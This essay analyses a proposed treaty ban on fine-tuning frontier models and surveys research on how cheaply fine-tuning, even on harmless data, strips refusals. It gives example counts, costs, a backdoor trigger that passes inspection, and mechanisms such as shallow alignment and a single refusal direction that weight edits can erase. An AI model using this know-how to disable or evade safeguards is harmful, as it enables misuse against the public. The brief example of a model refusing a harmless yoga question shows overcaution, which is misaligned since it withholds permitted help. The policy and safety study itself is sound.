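# Prohibiting fine-tuning of frontier models to preserve their safety training

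## What a fine-tuning ban would protect

A fine-tuning ban would prohibit further training of existing AI models. The idea belongs with proposed international agreements to limit how much computation developers may use to train a new model. Such a limit would not settle what happens to powerful models that already exist. States could let people keep using those models but forbid changes to them. The main reason to forbid changes is that developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a very small amount of extra training can remove these refusals.

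A ban could also stop people from making an old model more capable. This aim and protecting refusals call for different rules, because even a tiny training run can weaken refusals, while a substantial gain in capability usually takes a much larger run.

### Weights, training and refusals

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number that sets its strength, and these numbers are the model's weights. Whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that it does better on later examples. A model has far too many weights for anyone to set directly, so a developer who wants different behaviour has to train for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent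 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the number at hundreds of billions to trillions, and notes that no one can adjust them by hand to give a model a particular goal.

In pre-training, the first large training run, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but has learned little about which requests to decline.

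Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. It takes less computation but a great deal of human labour. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the training process rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to behave as its developer intends. A developer might train the model on requests for malware paired with refusals, or reward it for declining such requests. Researchers measure the result by the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests the model turns down.

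Commercial products usually have filters, separate software that blocks harmful inputs and outputs, in addition to the refusals trained into the model's weights. A fine-tuning ban protects only the safeguards in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters, leaving only the refusals.

### Fine-tuning, in full or with an adapter

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small dataset and for a particular purpose. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. That takes a lot of chip memory when the model is large, so many people train an adapter instead, most often with LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

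LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For example, a table of weights, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains two thin tables: B, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. Together, A and B hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. These added tables, called an adapter, form a small file that the holder of the model can attach or remove, and they can change the model's behaviour a good deal.

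Most fine-tuning has nothing to do with refusals. Grab, a food delivery and ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia, turns its drivers' street photographs into map data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API*, Grab fine-tuned GPT-4o with only 100 examples to locate traffic signs and count lane dividers. Lane-count accuracy rose by 20% over the unmodified model, and localisation of speed-limit signs improved by 13%. Grab never held GPT-4o's weights, because OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a hosted service in which the customer uploads data and OpenAI does the training. A total ban would end that service for every model it covered.

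### Old models under a new cap

The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on a chip. A compute cap is an agreed number of FLOP above which new training runs are illegal. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that most regulate models by the computation used to train them. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for instance, has a Moratorium Threshold that no state may let its developers cross and a Danger Threshold above which states must regulate developers.

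Computation is a proxy for capability, which is what negotiators would really like to limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody can tell what a model is capable of until after training, when it may be too late to contain it. A developer can estimate the FLOP before the run starts, and inspectors can check the figure by monitoring the chips. The proxy is rough, since better data and algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations.

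A cap applies to future training runs, so models that exceeded it before the agreement took effect ("over-cap models") need separate rules. The number of these models depends on where states set the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the caps in four proposals, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. For a cap of 10²⁴, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 over-cap models in mid-2025. For 10²⁵, MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives an estimate of about 30 as of 2025. Both counts are surely too low by now because developers have continued to train large models.

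The plans that address the question keep these models in use, although states could instead order them destroyed or lock them away. *The Closing Window* (2026) would let people keep running existing systems on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. MIRI's draft would also allow this.

That judgement rests mostly on the models' capabilities, not their refusals. MIRI's concern is superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and a model too weak to threaten humanity by itself stays too weak after someone removes its refusals. But removing refusals can make a model easier to misuse, and MIRI also notes that AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. If a model has that much knowledge, its refusals matter a great deal, and a rule that lets people use the model but not retrain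 it starts to make sense.

### Who would have to stop

A ban on all fine-tuning would affect customers, developers and states differently. Customers like Grab would lose a service. The developer would lose the ability to improve or repair its own model. A state might also hold the weights, either because it took custody of them under the agreement or because it had the model built, and its agencies could no longer adapt the model to uses such as military or intelligence work. It would be far easier to get developers and governments to accept a ban that bound only customers, but that ban would leave the people with the most resources and the best access free to remove any safety training they liked.

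When a model's weights are closed, only the developer or a custodian has a copy, and everyone else uses the model through a service. Every fine-tuning job has to go through that holder, who can refuse to run it.

Open weights are model weights that the developer has published for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to release open-weight models, stresses that nobody can recall the weights after release and that fine-tuning can get round the models' built-in safeguards. Some models above a 10²⁴ FLOP training cap already have open weights, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which MIRI estimates took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues accept that states cannot feasibly prevent people from using models like these, but think states can prevent large modifications to them.

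Leaked weights are weights that the developer meant to keep closed but that someone stole or published without permission. They are technically the same as open weights, since the holder can retrain the model without anyone's cooperation. Their legal status is different, and there may be fewer copies, at least for a while. The authorities have only one holder to find if a thief keeps the file private, but they soon have thousands to find if it is uploaded publicly.

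### The argument in four premises

Laid out as an argument, the case for the ban goes like this:

1. Safety training lowers the risk that people will use over-cap models to do serious harm.
2. Fine-tuning removes safety training cheaply.
3. States can enforce a ban on fine-tuning these models.
4. What the ban costs is an acceptable loss.

If all four premises hold, states that keep over-cap models in use should forbid anyone from fine-tuning them. The sections below test each premise separately, because any one could be false even if the others are true.

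Refusals can be bypassed even when nobody changes the weights. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) finds that sophisticated attackers still get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. It also reports that attacks through malicious prompts have become less successful over time, and that developers now layer several safeguards so that one failure matters less. Premise 1 therefore probably holds in a modest form, which is that refusals raise the effort that misuse takes. How much a ban protects then depends on how much harder it is to get past a model's refusals with prompts than to remove them by fine-tuning.

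Refusals are easy to train away, at least in the models covered by Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), which reports that ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, were enough to undo the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo. This strongly supports premise 2 but weakens premise 3. Inspectors look for large clusters of chips that draw a lot of power, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities become much harder to find below about 10,000 high-end AI chips. A twenty-cent job needs far fewer. Cheap removal of refusals therefore strengthens the case for a ban while making violations harder to catch by monitoring hardware. Closed weights avoid this problem because the enforcer can monitor the weights instead of searching for chips.

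Premise 4 covers more than lost business. It also has to cover the safety work that a ban would rule out.

### Safety training is fine-tuning too

Training a model to refuse and training it to comply are the same operation on different data. Both use examples or rewards to adjust the model's weights, so a technical definition has little room to distinguish them. MIRI's draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It classes any training of a model made before the agreement as post-training, whatever its purpose.

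A total ban therefore freezes safety training at the standard it had reached when the ban took effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers gather feedback from real use and keep updating their systems after release, often through continual fine-tuning. A total ban would be acceptable if a model's refusals were good and stayed good, but a developer that discovered a new way around them could not train the model to resist it. The developer could still change the filters, the standing instructions that the model receives with each request, and the other software around the weights. These measures help only while the weights stay closed, because anyone who obtains leaked weights gets the flawed model without that software.

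A ban could exempt safety training, but someone would then have to decide which runs qualify, based on the data, the code or the resulting model. Developers would have a strong incentive to describe upgrades as safety fixes. The exemption would make the rule more like a licensing system than a ban.

### Related limits that states and researchers have proposed

No published proposal appears to ban all fine-tuning of over-cap models to preserve their safety training. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two specifically limit changes to existing models. MIRI's draft forbids post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP and lets people fine-tune old models up to that limit. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues, requires a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities.

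Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) comes closer, though indirectly. It counts a fine-tuned model's training compute as the original model's compute plus whatever the fine-tuning added. On a strict reading, every fine-tuned version of a model over the compute cap would therefore also be over the cap. This is an inference from his accounting rule, which measures models and has no particular connection with refusals.

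Existing law attaches duties to fine-tuning but does not ban it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning compute likely counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. *The regulation of fine-tuning* explains when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations under the same Act.

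Limits of this sort mainly concern capability, and the size of a fine-tuning run is an imperfect guide even to that. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A limit in FLOP does very little to protect refusals. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion weights on 100,000 tokens, enough for several hundred short exchanges, would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. MIRI's ceiling for post-training is more than a million times higher.

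## How few examples remove refusals

Premise 2 is that fine-tuning removes safety training cheaply. Researchers have tested this since 2023. In the basic experiment, they send a model a list of harmful requests, count how many it answers, fine-tune it on a small dataset, and repeat the test. The size of the fine-tuning job depends on the model, the number of training examples, and the number of passes over them (epochs).

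### The founding results of 2023

The twenty-cent result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which people still cite most often, is now three years old. It comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights. They assembled 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

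GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after five passes over the ten harmful examples. Llama 2's rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. Using a hundred examples instead of fifty made little difference to either model. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on ten examples changed its weights only five times, once per pass. Qi and colleagues checked that no training example appeared in the test, so the models had started answering harmful requests in general rather than repeating memorised answers to particular questions.

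Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, found the same thing in a wider set of models. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models of 7 or 13 billion weights, from five organisations, on 100 examples each. This took about an hour on one GPU (the type of chip that runs and trains these models). The models answered between 0% and 25.5% of 200 harmful questions before fine-tuning and between 98.0% and 99.5% afterwards. The questions were about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, which the training examples had left out. The examples were also all in English, yet after fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

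Yang and colleagues fine-tuned that same Llama 2 model on different numbers of examples. It answered 93.0% of the questions after training on 50 examples, 99.5% after 100, and all of them after 500. They estimated that Meta had used about 100,000 examples for the model's safety training, roughly a thousand times as many as an outsider needed to undo it.

Fine-tuning also removed nearly all refusals from the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) trained an adapter that cut the model's refusal rate on 783 harmful questions from 95% to 0.6%. They used one GPU and spent less than $200, including data preparation. They got similar results with the two smaller Llama 2 models and with Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. They chose not to publish the dataset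 or the exact method, so this experiment gives no number of examples.

In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market. They trained it on 340 examples, about 88,000 tokens of text. GPT-4 answered 4 of 59 harmful test requests before fine-tuning and 56 afterward. They estimated that repeating the process would cost under $245, mostly for preparing the data, with about $63 for the fine-tuning itself.

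The figure of "a few hundred examples" comes from this experiment, but 340 was only the size of Zhan and colleagues' dataset. In an appendix, they report that about 30 examples, a tenth of the set, already brought the rate close to 100%. With so few examples, more of the answers were only partly harmful and included some language discouraging the user. The other 310 examples made compliance fuller, but someone willing to accept partly harmful answers would have needed only about 30.

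### Harmless data weakens refusals too

Refusals can weaken even when nobody is trying to remove them, so a ban that targeted only people who mean to remove them would miss these cases. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful. After a single pass over Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect on both. Llama 2 reached 18.8% after training on a dataset that teaches a model to discuss images.

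Larger adjustments at each training step, or fewer examples per step, also generally made the damage worse, so a customer who carelessly chose these settings could do more harm than a careful one with the same data. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the more affected subjects.

Later work finds the same pattern in newer models, though the damage depends heavily on the data. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems and, separately, on database code. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test requests. Five passes over the mathematics raised this to 7.6%, while five over the code raised it to 28.5% and twenty to 45.0%. Mistral-7B, which had weaker refusals to begin with, went from 23.6% to 62.4% after twenty passes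 over the code.

These rates are all well below the 90% or more that harmful examples produce. Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals but usually leaves most of them working. However, someone can deliberately choose harmless-looking data that removes refusals almost as effectively as harmful examples do. Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 87.3% with ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful. This took ten passes through the data instead of five, and after three passes the rate was only 7.3%.

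I think it follows that the purpose of a fine-tuning run and the content of its data are both poor predictors of how the run affects refusals. A ban limited to "malicious fine-tuning" would miss the customer who accidentally breaks a model's refusals while teaching it to write database queries, and the attacker whose dataset looks like that customer's.

### Has the number of examples changed?

The models of 2023 are obsolete, and developers have put much more work into safety training since then. If that work had made refusals harder to train away, removing them from newer models should take more examples.

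Newer models don't seem to resist this any better. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three newer open-weight models on 100 harmful examples from the 2023 work of Qi's group, again with five passes. Llama-3.1-8B went from answering 1.5% of the harmful requests to 95.5%, Mistral-7B from 23.6% to 98.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 12.1% to 98.8%. After twenty passes, all three answered every harmful request.

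Ten examples can also remove many refusals. In *Attack via Overfitting* (2025), ten harmful examples brought Llama 3 8B to a rate of 74.45%, and ten harmless ones brought it to 78.09%. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that five examples worked about as well as ten, and that a single example substantially increased harmful answers. OpenAI's service requires at least ten examples, so that minimum does not protect refusals.

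In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) lowered the safety scores of 16 models, including closed GPT and Gemini models, by fine-tuning them on a thousand harmless examples. That is many more than ten, but still a small dataset by the standards of commercial fine-tuning.

Some evidence points the other way. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) studies a related problem, where a model learns to comply only when a request contains a hidden trigger. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more harmful examples than Llama-3.1-8B to learn this, possibly because of OpenAI's training method, which is not public. In their own tests for *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the success of attacks varied a lot between models and did not change steadily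 with size. One family of attacks, which edits weights directly, had lost much of its effect on modern open models, but harmless examples could still weaken refusals.

In these results, the number of harmful examples needed to remove refusals has stayed somewhere between ten and a hundred since 2023, though the low end may have fallen.

The price of the computation needed to remove safety training has fallen. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing it from Llama 3 8B in five minutes on one GPU for less than $0.50, or in half an hour on a free online service. Llama 3 70B took 45 minutes and less than $2.50. This isn't directly comparable with the $200 that Lermen's group spent on a model of the same size, because their figure included preparing the data. *Badllama 3* also reports that the GPU time needed fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The training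 produces an adapter of less than 100 megabytes that anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can attach, so only one person has to do the training.

The GPU used, an Nvidia A100, performs less than 10¹⁸ FLOP in forty-five minutes, so even the larger of these jobs falls far below MIRI's limit on post-training compute.

The table lists the experiments that measured a model both before and after fine-tuning. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests the model answered, by each group's own standard. For Lermen's group, this is the share the model did not refuse.

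| Source | Model | Training examples | Passes | Cost | Test requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful | 5 | under $0.20 | 330 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful | 5 | – | 330 | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 harmful | 5 | – | 330 | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful | 25 | 1 GPU-hour | 200 | 0.0% | 98.5% |
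| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 harmful | 15 | 1 GPU-hour | 200 | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | unpublished | unpublished | under $200 | 783 | 5% | 99.4% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 harmful | 3 (implied by the cost estimate) | under $245 | 59 | 6.8% | 94.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 harmful | 5 | – | Qi's set | 1.5% | 95.5% |
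| Zhang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 100 harmful | 5 | – | Qi's set | 23.6% | 98.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 harmful | 5 | – | Qi's set | 12.1% | 98.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (harmless) | 1 | – | 330 | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (harmless) | 1 | – | 330 | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | mathematics (harmless) | 5 | – | Qi's set | 1.5% | 7.6% |
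| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | database code (harmless) | 5 | – | Qi's set | 1.5% | 28.5% |

### Does dilution help?

Real customers upload hundreds or thousands of examples, so a few harmful ones can be a small share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that in the hidden-trigger experiments, the amount of clean data hardly changed how many harmful examples an attacker needed. A percentage limit on harmful data would therefore be the wrong kind of rule, because the absolute number of harmful examples is what matters.

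Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data helps, at least partly. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo ended at a harmfulness rate of 23.0% instead of 91.8%, compared with 1.8% for the original model. The gain was smaller for fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, where adding 250 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. Whoever runs the training has to add these examples, so this protection is only available while the weights are closed.

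### How the researchers judged harm

The percentages in the table are hard to compare because the experiments used different methods. After training the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, Qi's group measured 80.0% and Yang's group 98.5%. Yang's group made 25 passes through the examples instead of five, and it counted any answer that broke the rules, while Qi's group counted only answers with the top grade for harm. The two groups also used different examples and questions. Differences in method alone can therefore produce a gap of 18.5 points, so the higher figures for Llama 3.1 don't prove that newer models are more fragile.

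Every method of judging the answers has a weakness. Lermen's group searched for stock phrases of refusal, which would miss a refusal in unusual words. For the main test, a person also read all the answers, and the group used the higher count of refusals. Zhang's group used a classifier, a separate model that labels answers as harmful or not. In Zhan's experiment, one author labelled the answers without knowing which model had written them, but partly harmful answers counted as successes, and the test had only 59 requests. Some were fairly mild. The original GPT-4 answered four of the requests, including one for tax advice and one for an article promoting gambling.

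These weaknesses affect the exact figures much more than the conclusion. No plausible grading error accounts for a rate rising from 2% to 90%. The smaller changes after harmless fine-tuning are less certain, since a different grader or set of questions could shift the rate by a few points.

A low harmfulness score after fine-tuning is also weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of harm. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose harmfulness rate was 4.2% on their ordinary test. The rate was 63.3% when the same requests included a secret phrase, so an inspector who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

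### Whether the model stays useful

Fine-tuning generally left the models in these experiments about as capable as before, which makes it more of a worry. Lermen's group tested its model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and the score went from 62% to 63%. In Zhan's experiment, GPT-4's MMLU score fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and it lost two or three points on some other reasoning tests. Yang's group averaged six ability tests for each of its models, and for most models the average changed by about a point or less.

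This matters for the ban because an attacker who pays only for a small fine-tuning job gets nearly all the capabilities the developer paid for in pre-training.

A model that no longer refuses may still be of little use to a wrongdoer. Yang's group had two people rate the answers of its 13-billion-weight model, and they put 76% of them in the most harmful category. But the raters judged only the text, and nobody tried to carry out the instructions. A model that knows little chemistry will still get it wrong after it stops refusing. *Attack via Overfitting* applies a stricter standard in part of its testing, requiring answers to be convincing and specific as well as compliant, but a confident, wrong recipe could also meet that standard.

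In Zhan's experiment, fine-tuning on a few hundred examples weakened some refusals without removing them. The researchers wrote 16 more complex requests, and the fine-tuned GPT-4 answered only 10 at first, a much lower rate than its 95% on the main test. It answered the other six after some further prompting, which did not work on the original GPT-4.

OpenAI has come closest to measuring real usefulness. Before it released the open-weight gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find the worst that an attacker might do with it. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below "High", the capability level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*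 (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well.

Some scepticism is fair because OpenAI was assessing its own product and wanted to release it, but the finding makes sense. Removing refusals gives people access to what a model already knows, and what gpt-oss knew was apparently not enough to make it very dangerous. The same cheap fine-tuning would pose a greater risk if applied to a closed model with more dangerous knowledge.

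### Fine-tuning compared with clever prompts

Lermen's group also compared fine-tuning with prompting. The unmodified Llama 2 models refused between 35% and 55% of harmful requests when a simple prompting trick was used. The fine-tuned 7- and 70-billion-weight versions refused none with the same trick, and the larger one refused only 5 of 520 without it.

These exact figures won't hold for current models, but the practical difference between prompting and fine-tuning probably will. Someone who relies on prompts has to get past the refusals again for each new request, and may fail, whereas a model that has been fine-tuned once will answer nearly everything.

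### Which models the evidence covers

A ban would not cover most of the models in these experiments. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, so by the rule of six operations per weight per token, the 70-billion-weight version took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the strictest proposed cap, 10²⁴. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, is also below it. Llama 3 70B is above it, at roughly 6 × 10²⁴. GPT-4 almost certainly is too, though OpenAI hasn't published a figure.

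Researchers have gone somewhat beyond these. *Attack via Overfitting* includes tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Guo and colleagues cover Gemini models. But developers have since released much stronger systems, and those systems' refusals would be the most important for a treaty to protect.

There is also little research on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Qwen3 8B, one of the models in *Attack via Overfitting*, can reason in this way. So can gpt-oss, but OpenAI tested it for dangerous abilities and did not measure how many examples it took to remove refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a finding that fine-tuning a model on worked reasoning can weaken its safety more than other fine-tuning does. That finding is about adding reasoning to an ordinary model, so it does not show whether a model that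 already reasons about a request would keep its refusals for longer.

Applying the results to the newest models therefore takes some extrapolation. The case for it is that the effect held in models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, both open and closed, across several developers and three years of safety training. A developer who believes its model is an exception can test this for a few hundred dollars.

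## Why safety training comes off so easily

The evidence suggests that refusals come off easily for general reasons, rather than because of a mistake in how Meta trained Llama 2. Fine-tuning does nothing to protect what a model learned earlier, and refusals rest on a small part of the model that is easy to change. Better safety training would fix a mistake specific to Llama 2, but these general causes could make the strongest current models lose their refusals as quickly as the ones researchers have tested.

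### What fine-tuning optimises

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the request and the answer so far. Supervised fine-tuning takes a dataset D of requests (x) paired with target answers (y) and adjusts the weights (θ) to make those answers more probable. In symbols, it minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x), summed over all the pairs in D.

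The training loss is the negative log of the probability of the whole answer. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so a token with probability p adds −log p to the loss. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9, and training does much more to raise the probability of the second.

Every term in the sum comes from D. If D contains no harmful requests, no term measures how the model answers them, so a change that makes the answers in D more probable lowers the sum even if it ruins the refusals. If D pairs harmful requests with helpful answers, losing the refusals itself lowers the sum. Old behaviour survives only because training starts from the developer's weights and a small run doesn't move them far. That is usually enough to preserve a model's general knowledge, so we still need to explain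 why it doesn't preserve the refusals.

Whoever runs the fine-tuning can add a second sum to the training loss, taken over examples of refusals, and choose its weight. Zhang and colleagues tested several methods of this kind and found that the best weight differed from task to task and that the protection weakened as training continued. With 100 harmful examples in the data, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 25.4% of the time after five passes with one method, compared with 95.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. After twenty passes with the same method, the rate was 64.7%.

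### The first few words of an answer

Safety training comes off easily partly because it mostly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested base models, which have had no safety training. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue. For Google's open-weight Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

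Before safety training, the models had already learned from ordinary text that the opening words of a refusal are followed by the rest of one. Safety training can therefore get nearly all of its measured effect by making one stock opening likely, and it seems to do roughly that. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on the text of harmful answers. Their predictions differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that.

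"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" attributes the shallowness of safety training to the training data. People who write example refusals don't start with half a bomb recipe and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so training rarely has a harmful continuation to penalise. In an extreme case, a model could give the first word of a harmful answer a probability of zero but be certain to complete the answer once that word was there. It would pass an ordinary test of refusals, but anything that got the first word out would get the rest. Llama 2 was not that bad, but it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

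This fits the formula above. A safety-trained model gives the opening tokens of a helpful answer to a harmful request a very low probability, so those tokens add the most to the sum. Fine-tuning therefore has its strongest effect on the same tokens that safety training made unlikely. In an experiment with 100 harmful examples, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

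The best evidence that the opening tokens matter comes from an experiment that protected them. Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original ones. Llama 2 then gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time instead of 88.9%, and Gemma 1.9% instead of 81.6%. Both models still learned ordinary tasks about as well, apart from a modest loss for Llama 2 in mathematics. Like adding refusals to the data, the penalty works only while the weights are closed.

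Shallowness can't fully explain why safety training comes off so easily. The same researchers trained a version of Llama 2 to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening. Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer then worked only 2.8% of the time, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the model. In several cases the damage was somewhat less thorough. Shallow refusals also result from particular training methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged method whose effect reaches much further into the answer. A deeper refusal is harder to get past with a prompt, but the fine-tuning formula still has no term for preserving it.

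It is also unclear how far the finding extends to reasoning models, where refusal may depend on the reasoning before the answer rather than on the answer's opening words.

### A small part of the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and often find that one direction in this space corresponds to a recognisable property of the text, such as its language or sentiment.

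In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a single direction in the activations that controls refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Erasing this direction from a model's activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the activations directly. Erasing the direction also had very little effect on the models' other abilities.

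That partly explains why fine-tuning removes refusals but leaves knowledge intact. Refusals depend on something like a single switch, which a few small updates can turn off. The same updates can't erase a model's knowledge of chemistry, because it is spread across a huge number of weights.

Later research found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble a model's statement that it lacks some ability. But pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect on how often it refused. The paper's explanation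 is that all 11 kinds share a core, with smaller parts that shape the style of each.

Some of the change from one direction to five probably comes from closer study, though people sometimes summarise it as newer models having moved beyond a single direction. Models from the Llama 3 family appear both in Arditi's experiments and in the work that found five dimensions. Five is also still a very small share of the several thousand dimensions in a model. Removing every kind of refusal may take more care, but there is no evidence here that safety training has spread through the model the way its knowledge has.

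Arditi and colleagues showed that someone who holds the weights can disable refusals by editing them directly, without a training run or harmful examples. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that edited versions of nearly every popular open-weight model appear within days of its release. A treaty that banned further training but not other changes to the weights would still permit these edits.

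### How harmless data trains away refusals

Neither mechanism described so far requires harmful data. Zhang and colleagues compared how safety training and training on ordinary tasks change a model's weights. The changes that strengthen refusals all lie within a narrow set of directions, and a single example of a refusal is enough to find the main one. The changes from ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding spread over a much wider range of directions, and they often partly oppose the safety changes. Training on a harmless task can therefore weaken refusals as a side effect, and more of it weakens them further.

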